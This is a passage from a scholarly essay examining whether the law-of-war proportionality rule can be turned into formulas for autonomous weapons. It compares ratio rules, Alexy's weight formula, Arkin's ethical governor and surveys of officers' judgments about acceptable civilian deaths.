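Under a fixed ratio, the number of permitted deaths rises linearly with military advantage. If one launcher justifies two deaths, a target worth a hundred launchers justifies two hundred. A commander could reasonably hold instead that each further point of advantage justifies fewer additional deaths. The ratio also stays the same for the whole war, so a change in circumstances can affect the verdict only through the target's score.

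### A weighted sum

Another candidate gives each good and each harm its own weight and adds them up. An attack passes if

*a* × advantage − *b* × deaths − *c* × injuries − *d* × damage ≥ 0

If deaths are the only harm, this is the fixed ratio again, with *k* equal to *a*/*b*. The weighted sum becomes useful when an attack causes several kinds of harm, as in the choice between two approaches to the launcher. Diving from the north gave 0.9 expected deaths and 3 injuries, and diving from the east gave 0.7 deaths and 9 injuries. The eastern approach saves 0.2 deaths but causes 6 more injuries, so the two are equally harmful if an injury weighs one thirtieth as much as a death (0.2 ÷ 6).

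| Weight of an injury | Harm from the north | Harm from the east | Less harmful approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 of a death | 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 | 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15 | North |
| 1/50 of a death | 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96 | 0.7 + 0.18 = 0.88 | East |

Neither weight is absurd, because "injury" covers both a broken wrist and the loss of both legs. A designer could divide injuries into grades, but each grade would need its own weight.

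Adding the terms also assumes that they don't affect one another, so destroying a clinic counts the same whether or not there is another clinic in the next street.

### Why a ranking of targets is not enough

An officer may be willing to say that a bridge is a more valuable target than the launcher without being willing to say how much more valuable. It would be convenient if the order were enough. Suppose two officers both rank the bridge above the launcher but give it different scores, and *k* is 0.5:

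| | Launcher's score | Bridge's score | Deaths allowed at the launcher | Deaths allowed at the bridge | Three expected deaths at the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | Pass |
| Second officer | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | Fail |

The officers agree on the order, on the exchange rate and on the expected deaths, and the formula still gives opposite verdicts.

Knowing the gap between the targets' scores would not be enough either. If the first officer added 2 to both scores, the gap would stay at 4 points, but the limits would rise from 2 and 4 deaths to 3 and 5. The officer can change the scores without changing the limits only by multiplying every score by the same number and dividing *k* by it. For example, scores of 40 and 80 with a *k* of 0.05 give the original limits.

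So the scores must have a true zero, and "twice the advantage" must mean something. Weight in kilograms meets this condition, but temperature in Celsius doesn't, because 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Officers who grade targets from 1 to 10 usually produce something closer to a ranking, and a program that multiplies those grades by *k* treats them as if they were measurements like weight.

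### Dominance

A designer who distrusts these numbers can choose a rule that needs no exchange rate between deaths and military advantage. Under a dominance rule, the program rejects an attack only if an available alternative offers more advantage and less harm. Suppose a dive from the north has an 85 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and 0.9 expected deaths, while a dive from the west has a 90 per cent chance and 0.6 expected deaths. The western approach is better on both counts, so the program can reject the northern one without knowing how many deaths a launcher is worth.

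The dominance rule can't replace the proportionality rule, because it would allow the bombing of the sock-knitters' refugee camp if there were no other way to stop the supply of socks. Leaving the camp alone would cause far less harm but would give up a tiny advantage, so it isn't better on both counts and the rule doesn't forbid the bombing.

Dominance fits the duty to take precautions much better, including the rule in article 57(3) on choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage. Kwik and colleagues turn that rule into a pairwise comparison in which the program selects the less harmful of two attacks with roughly equal advantage.

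To apply "roughly equal", someone still has to set a number for how close two scores must be. Suppose advantage scores within half a point count as similar, and three targets score 4.8, 4.4 and 4.0, with three, two and one expected deaths. The program replaces the first target with the second, which has a similar score and fewer expected deaths, and then replaces the second with the third for the same reason. Each step follows the rule, but the program ends up selecting a target that scores 0.8 below the first, which is too far apart to count as similar.

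### Alexy's weight formula

Constitutional courts weigh things without a common unit when they decide whether a law restricts a right too much for the sake of a public benefit. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that this balancing is irrational and endangers rights. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy answered that it has a rational structure, as Alexy explains in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*. He expresses that structure as a "weight formula", which Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, compares with the ordinary application of a rule to facts. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* describes its three factors. For two competing aims, 1 and 2, the formula is:

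weight of 1 relative to 2 = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

*I* is how severely the decision affects each aim, *W* is the aim's importance apart from the particular case, and *R* is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy grades severity as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and reliability as certain (1), plausible (½) or not evidently false (¼). The restriction is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate.

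In one of Alexy's examples, a law requires tobacco companies to print health warnings. The restriction on their business is light, and the health reasons are serious. If the other factors are equal, the result is 1 ÷ 4, so the law is justified.

For the launcher, the formula divides the harm to residents by the military advantage. Suppose three officers give protecting the residents and gaining the advantage equal importance in the abstract, and agree that the harm would be serious and the advantage certain.

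| Officer's view | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is plausible and the advantage moderate | (4 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1) | 1, a stalemate |
| The harm is plausible and the advantage serious | (4 × ½) ÷ (4 × 1) | ½, justified |
| The harm is certain and the advantage moderate | (4 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1) | 2, disproportionate |

All three calculate correctly. A difference of one grade doubles or halves the result, which is enough to change the verdict.

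The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If severity ran 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4, the order of the grades would be the same, but the first officer's stalemate would become 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the attack would be justified. With only three grades, one death and sixty deaths would presumably both count as serious and receive the same severity value. Stalemates are also common, making up 19 of the 81 possible combinations of grades when the abstract weights are equal.

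Some of Alexy's critics accept his basic approach. *Una vez más* finds wide agreement on the principles behind the formula but calls its mathematical expression highly open to criticism. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory is only partly accurate as a description of the German Constitutional Court's decisions and fits poorly when the court strikes down a statute. A developer therefore can't treat the formula as a summary of how judges decide.

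The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor offers an account that depends less on particular numbers. In *The Logic of Proportionality*, he holds that people who judge proportionality reason about quantities even when they use no numbers. They estimate how much each possible plan would advance or damage every relevant value, and they consider how much each value matters. Załuski, in *Remarks on Giovanni Sartor's Paper, The Logic of Proportionality*, describes this reasoning as quantitative but non-numerical.

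People reason this way about physical things when they see that one pile of sand is much larger than another without weighing either. If Sartor is right, an officer's judgment about the apartment block can be rational even though she can't state an exchange rate. This is a good defence of the officer, but it gives a programmer little to work with. Someone has to decide how to represent "a great advantage" and "a slight harm" before a program can compare them, and the officer's reasoning doesn't determine what numbers to use.

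### Arkin's ethical governor

Few computer models for military decision support attempt proportionality at all, as Maathuis (2026) notes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built an early prototype with funding from the US Army Research Office. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. It sits between the program that controls an armed robot and the parts that carry out its commands, and it works in five steps:

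1. The control program proposes a lethal action.
2. The governor converts sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It checks the statements against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether at least one rule of engagement requires the attack. If none does, the robot doesn't fire.
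5. It searches for a weapon and a release position. Starting with the most effective weapon, it looks for the position that would destroy the target with the least "carnage". If the carnage is still too high for a target of that importance, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

The comparison of harm with advantage happens in the fifth step, where the governor consults a table. People rate the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5, and the table gives the highest level of incidental harm that each rating permits:

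| Military necessity | Highest permitted incidental harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the nearby cultural landmark, without assessing proportionality. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

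The program's search for that position was useful. But the danger to the people in the taxi counted as acceptable because someone had rated targets in the area at 2, had decided that a rating of 2 permits low harm, and had set the boundary between low and medium harm so that a few deaths counted as low. The designers describe the values in the table as purely hypothetical. The table is in effect a ratio rule with steps instead of a straight line, and it resembles the preset maximum that Schmitt suggests for autonomous weapons.

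The details would need work before anyone could test against them. "High" has no upper limit, so a target rated 5 would justify any number of civilian deaths unless the designer added a cap. The estimate of carnage also counts casualties among enemy and friendly soldiers, which are not incidental harm.

### The model of Zurek, Kwik and van Engers

A later design follows the targeting cycle, the sequence in which NATO commanders set goals, examine targets, choose weapons, carry out the attack and assess the result. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, convert it into a series of modules:

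1. The commander states the goals as minimum scores, for instance for ground gained or for disruption of the enemy's activity.
2. The program lists the available "decisions", each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery, and removes those aimed at unlawful targets.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining decision and their probabilities, and drops results whose probability falls below a cut-off.
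4. A function called Φ gives every result one score for military advantage and another for the well-being of civilians, which falls as harm rises.
5. The program multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds up the products to get expected scores.
6. It applies five tests: compliance with weapons treaties, the commander's minimum scores, the choice between similar targets under article 57(3), proportionality, and minimisation of harm.
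7. It ranks the decisions that pass all five by military advantage. If none passes, the program reports that no lawful attack would meet the commander's goals.

People supply numbers at four of these steps. The commander sets the minimum scores, and someone chooses the probability cut-off. The function Φ is either a formula that experts write or a statistical model trained on results that human annotators have scored. The proportionality test also needs the coefficient *p*, for which the paper proposes no value.

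Zurek and colleagues think that the main difficulty lies in the scores, not in the balancing. Rieke Arendt, a doctoral researcher in law, took nearly the opposite view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). She saw no inherent problem in simulating the effects of an attack or in assigning values to targets beforehand, but she wrote that nobody had found a way to quantify the final weighing. Until someone does, she concluded, autonomous weapon systems may attack only where harm to civilians is unlikely.

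The disagreement is smaller than it looks because a designer can move the difficulty between *k* and the annotators' scores. Suppose annotators give the launcher 4 points and *k* is 0.5. The designer could instead ask them how many expected deaths the launcher would justify. They would answer 2, and *k* would become 1. The formula would then seem to contain no moral judgment because the annotators had already made it in their answers.

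Their tests also show how easily a formula can go wrong. As printed, the proportionality test allows an attack if its military advantage is no greater than *p* times the civilian score. Suppose *p* is 1 and two attacks do the same harm, giving each a civilian score of 2. The attack on a target worth 1 point passes, but the attack on a target worth 4 points fails because the target is too valuable. This is probably a slip, since the earlier paper by the same three researchers has the inequality the right way round.

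A less obvious problem with the minimisation test is that it passes only the decision with the highest ratio of advantage to harm. Suppose one attack scores 10 points for military advantage with two expected deaths, and another scores 4 points with one. The first yields 5 points per death and the second 4, so the program rejects the attack that would kill fewer people. Kwik and colleagues point out that the law lets commanders decline a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. That is a reason to permit the first attack, but not to forbid the second.

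*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a formal model of this kind. Experiments can show that a program applies its tests as written, but not that a particular *p* is right unless there is an oracle to check it against.

Zurek also worked with Taylor Woodcock and two others on *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), which presents a weighting model for decision-support systems. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), Woodcock has since concluded that such systems currently cannot make the contextual and value-based judgments that proportionality requires.

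### The incommensurability argument

In all these designs, people set the exchange rate between harm and advantage. Some philosophers would say people have to set it, because no correct rate exists for a program to discover. US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in 1988 by comparing one kind of judicial balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

The lack of a common unit does not by itself rule out comparison. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability, which is the lack of such a unit, from incomparability, which means that no comparison holds at all. One can judge that a brilliant novel is better than a feeble song without a unit of artistic merit.

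Joseph Raz defended a stronger claim in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called two options "incommensurable" when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that such options exist, although people tend to assume that two options must be equal if neither is better.

Suppose an officer has to choose between attacking the launcher and holding fire, which would leave a nearby town at risk. After careful thought, she judges that neither option is better. Now suppose that a slightly different dive would save the residents one broken window. This makes the attack a little better than it was, but she still doesn't judge it better than holding fire. If the two options had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it the better option, so according to this argument they were never equal.

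A formula that gives each option a single number cannot reproduce the officer's judgments. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If attacking and holding fire have the same score, attacking with one fewer broken window must score higher than holding fire.

The two options may have exact values, and the officer may simply have failed to notice the difference. A traveller who lifts two suitcases may likewise be unable to tell which is heavier, even after a postcard is slipped into one, though both have exact weights. But the traveller can weigh the suitcases, and nobody can measure the options' values. If the right exchange rate exists but can't be detected, the developer still has no grounds for choosing *k* = 0.5.

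Chang draws a different conclusion from such cases in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), where she proposes a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, being "on a par". Two options on a par are comparable, but a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. A specification could include parity as a third result between "excessive" and "not excessive", though someone would still have to say where parity begins and ends.

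In "Proportionality and Incommensurability" (2014), the Oxford legal philosopher Timothy Endicott accepts that judges in human rights cases have to weigh interests that can't be measured on a common scale, but he denies that this alone discredits their decisions. The law often gives a person the responsibility to decide such a case. By the same reasoning, a commander can decide responsibly without an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. This defence doesn't apply to a formal specification, because the rate has to be set before anyone runs the calculation.

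### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people make such comparisons every day. Governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, doctors decide which patient to treat first, and commanders approve or refuse attacks. Almost everybody would agree that two hundred deaths would be excessive in an attack on the launcher and that one broken window would not. Lives and military gains are therefore at least partly comparable.

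But the clear cases leave a wide range for *k*. Suppose the launcher scores 4, all reasonable commanders would accept 0.1 expected deaths, and all would refuse 40. Then *k* lies between 0.025 and 10, a 400-fold range. The attacks that a tester most needs help with fall between these clear cases.

Economists and decision theorists reply, more technically, that consistent choices imply an exchange rate between harm and advantage. Suppose a commander accepts three expected deaths to destroy one launcher but refuses one expected death to destroy another of the same value. If she had reversed both decisions, she would still have destroyed one launcher, with two fewer expected deaths. To avoid such waste across many decisions, she has to choose as if applying a single rate. An observer could then work out the rate from her choices, even if she had never thought of it as a number.

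This is a good reason for an armed force to want consistency, but it doesn't refute Raz. The theorems that derive numbers from choices normally assume that a person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, and that indifference behaves like equality. The officer's preferences in the small-improvement argument don't meet that assumption.

Commanders could each be consistent and still use different rates. One with a *k* of 0.25 would accept up to one expected death for the launcher, while one with a *k* of 1 would accept up to four. A third could consistently accept a hundred deaths for every launcher. Fitting *k* to officers' survey answers would therefore show only what rate those officers use, and the developer would still need a reason to treat it as the legal standard.

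The last reply relies on the wording of the proportionality rule, which forbids excessive harm but does not require the attacker to show that the advantage is greater than the harm. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* makes the same point about constitutional law. On the usual definition, a restriction on a right is disproportionate only if it outweighs the aim. In some cases neither outweighs the other, and the restriction is then lawful.

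This reply is more useful to a specifier than the others because it fits the margin that the reasonable commander standard allows. The specification can pass all the cases in the middle, so it doesn't have to settle them. If the rates reasonable commanders use run from 0.25 to 1, only the upper end matters, and the launcher's limit is 4 × 1, or four expected deaths. The attack passes at 0.9, 1.05 and 3 expected deaths, and fails at 5.

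The specifier now needs one number instead of a complete theory of value, but that number is no easier to defend. Defending it means explaining why a commander with a rate of 1 is reasonable and one with a rate of 1.1 is not. "Reasonable" has no sharper boundary than "excessive", so the edge of the permitted range is still vague.

### Which formulas survive

Two conditions can be applied even if harm and advantage are incommensurable, because neither needs an exchange rate between them. The first, the dominance rule, can catch a failure to take precautions, such as when the munition dives from the north although the western approach offers less harm and more advantage. The second requires that if the function permits one attack, it also permits any attack with less harm and more advantage in otherwise identical circumstances. A tester can check this by changing one input at a time. This check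 would reveal the reversed inequality in the 2023 model, where raising the target's value turned a pass into a failure.

These conditions are too weak to enforce the proportionality rule. A function that approved every attack, including the bombing of the refugee camp, would satisfy the second condition.

The fixed ratio and the weighted sum can classify the bombing of the camp as disproportionate, and they can still be used to record an exchange rate between harm and advantage that a responsible person has chosen. Alexy's formula is more useful as a record of reasoning. An officer who uses it has to state how serious she thinks the harm is and how sure she is of the facts, so another officer can see exactly where they disagree.

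Once the inputs exist, a computer can work out *k* × *A* − *H* millions of times in a second, and a search program could use the result as its score. The difficulty is justifying the inputs. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* separates the internal justification of a decision, whose structure the weight formula expresses, from its external justification. For every formula here, the internal justification shows that the verdict follows from the numbers, while the external justification has to defend the numbers themselves, and neither the treaty nor the mathematics provides that defence. If the bridge scores 5 and an attack on it is expected to kill 2.8 civilians, the attack fails with a *k* of 0.5 and passes with a *k* of 0.6, and no legal source gives a basis for choosing between the two values.

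## Using the judgments of officers and experts as the standard

If neither the treaty nor the mathematics supplies an exchange rate between harm and advantage, a developer could try to derive one from people's judgments. The law already refers to a person, the reasonable commander, so it seems natural to consult many experienced officers. The developer would show them a few thousand simulated attacks, record which ones they call excessive, and train a model to predict their verdicts on new attacks, without anyone having to choose *k* or write a formula.

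This plan needs officers who largely agree, or who disagree in ways the law can accept.

### How far experts and officers agree

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) compared 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. A developer would struggle to find better annotators than the academics and officers. About 70 per cent of the academics considered themselves qualified to serve on an official inquiry, and 62 per cent of the officers had combat experience. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report by three of the researchers, gives the scenarios and results in detail.

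No experiment can show that a value judgment is true, so the researchers looked for signs of reliability. They checked whether the members of a group agreed, whether their answers changed with the military value of the target, and whether irrelevant details affected them. They treated agreement as the main criterion. It is necessary for reliability but doesn't guarantee it, because experts can agree on a mistake.

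All participants read about an invented war in which one state has invaded another without justification. After two weeks of heavy losses, the defender has a chance to bomb a military target. In one scenario, the target is the invader's general headquarters. Bombing it would have considerable strategic value, although nobody can predict how much it would help to win the war or save lives. In the other scenario, the target is a fairly small air base, and the invader has two more. Both targets are close to a densely populated area, there is no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow.

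Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could then allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, write down the highest number of civilian deaths they would allow, or reply that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers told them to ignore injuries and damage, so they did not have to weigh these against deaths.

The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the citizens did, which the researchers took as a sign that both groups understood the principle. Those who wrote down a number gave these answers:

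| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| US citizens | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Even within the middle half, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, the academics' limits for the headquarters differ by a factor of ten. The table also understates the disagreement because it omits everyone who answered "none" or "almost any". Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters.

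Academic discipline and combat experience made little difference to the answers, but nationality made a large one. The middle half of the American officers' answers for the headquarters spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. The Americans also tended to allow more deaths. Statman and colleagues divided each group's span by its median answer and proposed 1 as the highest ratio compatible with reliable judgment. Every group exceeded it. The non-American academics came closest, at 1.15, and the American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43, both for the headquarters. The researchers chose the cut-off of 1 themselves, but 5.43 would exceed any plausible alternative.

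Academics and officers were sensitive to the target's value, and on average allowed more deaths at the headquarters than at the air base. The citizens showed no reliable difference. But the officers' median was 50 for both targets, so a program that copied the median officer would treat a general headquarters and a small air base as equally valuable, although the officers generally did not.

To test for bias, the researchers varied the order of the scenarios, described the attack to some participants as a past event, and told some that it would kill about 30 civilians. They report that the figure of 30 influenced the academics and citizens, and the order influenced the academics, but they found no such effects among the officers. The evidence for these effects is weak, since none is significant at the usual 5 per cent level in their regression table.

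In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had been looking for a coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths. This is the *k* of the fixed ratio. The researchers had thought experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't".

### Facts, politics and unidentified bystanders

Some of the variation follows political lines. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them graduate law students, to judge a plan for a targeted killing, a military strike on an individual suspected of terrorism. Each read one of sixteen versions, which combined four goals with four levels of risk to people's rights.

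The experts' approval rose by 20 percentage points when the goal changed from punishing an attack to preventing one, and by about 24 points when the suspects' car was outside the city, where fewer bystanders were at risk. But it hardly changed when the attack to be prevented was described as severe. The researchers found this surprising and suggested that the wording or the sample size might explain it. If the result is real, a model trained on these answers would learn to ignore how much harm a strike prevents, which should matter a great deal to the strike's value.

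Political views had a larger effect. With the other variables held constant, hawks approved of the plan 90.9 per cent of the time, centrists 78.1 per cent and doves 52.1 per cent. Hawks and doves reacted to changes in the facts in much the same way but started from different levels of approval. The make-up of a panel can therefore change its verdict. At these rates, a panel of eight hawks and two doves would cast about 83 per cent of its votes for the plan, while a panel of two hawks and eight doves would cast about 60 per cent.

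The researchers also asked separately whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it would do so with minimal harm to rights, and whether the final balance was acceptable. Requiring a yes to all four questions made approval less likely, but it did not weaken the influence of ideology.

*Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) found a similar divide among members of the public in six studies in Israel and the United States. According to *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026), most participants read about a country fighting in self-defence that plans to strike a military headquarters in a populated area, then gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they considered morally acceptable.

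Right-wing participants gave higher numbers than left-wing participants. This held whether the enemy was a real adversary, a strategic partner or an invented country, and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking state or as outside observers. The researchers linked the gap mainly to how much weight people gave to fairness and protecting individuals from harm, rather than to loyalty to their own group.

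In the last study, they showed people figures suggesting that their own political camp either accepted or opposed civilian casualties. This changed what participants believed about their camp but not how many casualties they themselves accepted. Although the participants were not officers, the result should discourage developers who hope that annotators will converge after seeing each other's answers.

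The political gap may be smaller among people whose views on a conflict do not rest on moral conviction. In *When ideology matters*, Reifen Tagar, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 119 Jewish Israelis just after a war and found little or no difference between left and right in this group's acceptance of collateral damage. Armed forces could look for annotators like these, but they would then have to explain why people without moral convictions about a war should set its moral limits.

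People also tend to approve a strike more readily when they know nothing about a bystander than when they know the bystander is innocent. This matters for the munition because its sensors can rarely identify the people near a target. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 464 Americans whether a pilot should fire on a farmhouse that contained a maker of chemical weapons and one other person. When the other person was an innocent farmer, 24.2 per cent said yes, compared with 58.5 per cent when nobody knew anything about the other person. A repeat of the experiment four years later produced a similar pattern.

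Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires the opposite, that attackers treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Officers know this rule better than the public does and may apply it more faithfully. But if they share even part of the public's tendency, a model trained on their answers will count the unidentified residents of the apartment block as less than full civilians. A tester could check for this by changing only a bystander's label from "civilian" to "unknown" and seeing whether the model's verdict changes.

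### What people mean by "reasonable"

Officers could all agree and still be wrong. "Reasonable" can mean what people usually do or what they ought to do. A survey of commanders' decisions could establish only what they usually do, and if that were the standard, an army that routinely killed ten civilians for every launcher it destroyed would make ten deaths per launcher reasonable.

In "How People Judge What Is Reasonable" (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested whether ordinary people take "reasonable" to mean average or ideal. He asked them to estimate the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of things that courts deal with, such as lawyers' fees, interest rates and delays before a trial. The reasonable amount usually fell between the other two, and Tobia concluded that "reasonable" combines both meanings.

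Suppose officers say that commanders usually accept three expected deaths to destroy a launcher like the one beside the apartment block, but ideally would accept only one. If the usual and ideal numbers counted equally, the reasonable limit would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 deaths. If the ideal counted three times as much as the usual, the limit would be 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Tobia did not study war, so his results don't supply the weights. Officers could also give three different limits for the same launcher depending on whether they were asked what commanders usually do, what they should do or what would be reasonable.

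Statman and colleagues asked participants for their own judgments, whereas the reasonable commander standard concerns whether a reasonable commander *could* have accepted the harm. People may agree more about that. One officer might personally accept no more than one death and another up to four, yet both might say that any limit between one and four is reasonable. The wide spread in their own answers would then be consistent with a standard that leaves a margin of judgment. A developer who wants to learn the legal standard should therefore ask officers where the reasonable range ends, as well as what they would do themselves.

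### From a spread of answers to a verdict

Suppose ten officers study the attack on the launcher and each writes down the highest number of expected deaths they would accept. Their answers are invented:

0.2, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 30

The developer could train a model to give the single limit closest to these answers, but that limit depends on how closeness is measured. Minimising the squared errors gives the average, 4.97, while minimising the absolute errors gives the median, 2. An attack with three expected deaths would be allowed under the first limit but not the second, so a routine technical setting decides a question about the law of war. The difference was far greater in the experiment by Statman and colleagues, where the officers' median for the headquarters was 50 deaths and their average was 11,448 because a few people had written enormous numbers.

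The median is the much better summary of the answers, but it is not a legal standard. Four of the ten officers would accept three expected deaths. If even one of those four is a reasonable commander, an attack expected to kill three people is lawful, even though three is above the median. The median also depends on who is on the panel, as the Israeli hawks and doves showed, and the law does not.

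A more honest use of the answers is to keep the range and report one of three verdicts. Suppose "nearly all" means at least nine of the ten officers:

| Expected deaths | Officers who accept the attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | Acceptable to nearly all |
| 0.9 | 8 | Disputed |
| 1.05 | 6 | Disputed |
| 3 | 4 | Disputed |
| 8 | 1 | Excessive to nearly all |

Nearly all respondents consider an attack acceptable at up to 0.5 expected deaths and excessive above 6. They disagree about attacks between those figures, including the attack on the launcher, whether or not the modeller counts the hospital patients.

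This scheme fits the evidence better than a single number does. Commenting on their results, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan observe that experts agree only in extreme cases, where the harm is either very small or far too large for the target. They suggest that the treaty's drafters may have meant only the second kind of case by "excessive". If so, a test that fails an attack only when nearly all officers call it excessive would come close to what the drafters intended.

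The scheme still contains numbers that someone has to choose. If "nearly all" were set at 80 per cent, for example, the attack with 0.9 expected deaths would qualify as acceptable. With only ten officers, one person can also move a boundary. If the officer who wrote 0.5 had written 1, nine of the ten would have accepted 0.9 deaths. A larger panel makes the estimate more precise. When the true share of officers who accept an attack is 90 per cent, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points with ten officers and 3 points with a hundred. But an armed force would have to survey the hundred officers about every kind of target, and again whenever the war changed enough to alter a target's value.

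The developer also cannot use the count to decide how to treat the officer who wrote 30. Under the reasonable commander standard, that officer's view makes an attack with eight expected deaths lawful if the officer is reasonable, and has no effect otherwise. If the developer calls the view unreasonable because few officers share it, "reasonable" just means "usual". Rejecting the view as wrong requires a standard independent of the survey, and the developer conducted the survey because no such standard was available.

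A high rate of agreement can hide these problems. Suppose two officers judge 100 simulated attacks. Both call 80 of them acceptable, both call 4 excessive, and they disagree about the other 16. They agree on 84 per cent of the attacks, which sounds good. But each of them called 88 attacks acceptable, so two people who gave that answer equally often at random would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79 per cent. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

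kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.84 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Most of the apparent agreement comes from a test set full of easy cases. The problem gets worse in a simulation that searches for failures, because it targets attacks near the boundary, where officers disagree most.

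### Judging the process instead of the number

Amichai Cohen, a specialist in international law, drew a different conclusion from the experiment. He told the Israel Democracy Institute that, because there is no agreed number, reviewers should concentrate on how a force reached its decision and how it investigated the harm afterwards. He gives his reasoning in a comment in the report by Statman and colleagues, setting out the view that the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose and that the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. On this view, besides the familiar duties to reduce the harm and warn civilians, a commander must gather the information a reasonable commander would. The person who knows most about the likely effects should make the decision, as far as time allows, and the force must investigate whenever civilians are hurt.

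Much of this is easier to check from a trace than excessiveness. A test can establish whether the munition used the latest surveillance image, whether headquarters had updated the launcher's value, and whether the munition compared other approaches before it dived. Two reviewers with the same trace should usually agree on these points.

The process cannot be the whole standard, though. A staff could gather all the information, compare every alternative, record each step and then bomb the refugee camp because the refugees were knitting socks for soldiers. The attack would still be disproportionate. Some of Cohen's duties also depend on the word "reasonable", which caused the original problem, since only a judgment can determine how much information a reasonable commander would gather. A review of the process is best used alongside the three verdicts, because it can identify faults in a disputed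 attack that the count of officers does not settle.

*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a later philosophical article about the same experiment, goes further, arguing that the experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. This means asking whether a conscientious commander who took civilian lives seriously could have acted this way. That may be a good way to train and select officers, but it gives a developer no function to run, because a munition's trace records estimates and movements, and a careful or careless choice of settings could produce the same dive.

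### What a questionnaire leaves out

A survey may exaggerate how much officers would disagree in practice. A commander considering a strike on a headquarters usually has a staff, a legal adviser, an estimate of collateral damage and the chance to ask for more intelligence, whereas the participants had a page of text. They knew that the headquarters had "considerable" strategic value but not whether losing it would paralyse the enemy for an hour or a month. Some may have imagined that the strike would win the war, and others that it would only briefly inconvenience the enemy.

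Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who also commented on the report by Statman and colleagues, attributes the disagreement partly to such differing estimates of military advantage. He gives two other causes, the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions, which range from refusing to kill any civilians to holding that a large enough advantage justifies any number of civilian deaths. He recommends stating the advantage in lives saved wherever possible.

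A developer could use this advice to separate the causes. Suppose officers first judge the launcher from a short description, then learn that it has twelve rockets, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing one person in the town, so destroying it would save an average of 1.2 lives. If their limits move closer together, they had been assuming different facts, and if not, they are weighing the same facts differently.

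Kremnitzer also suggests asking what loss among one's own civilians would seem acceptable if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. An officer who accepts two expected deaths among the residents of the apartment block but only half an expected death among her own civilians is showing a preference for her own side that has no basis in the proportionality rule. The developer could then discount her first answer, but the second wouldn't necessarily be right.

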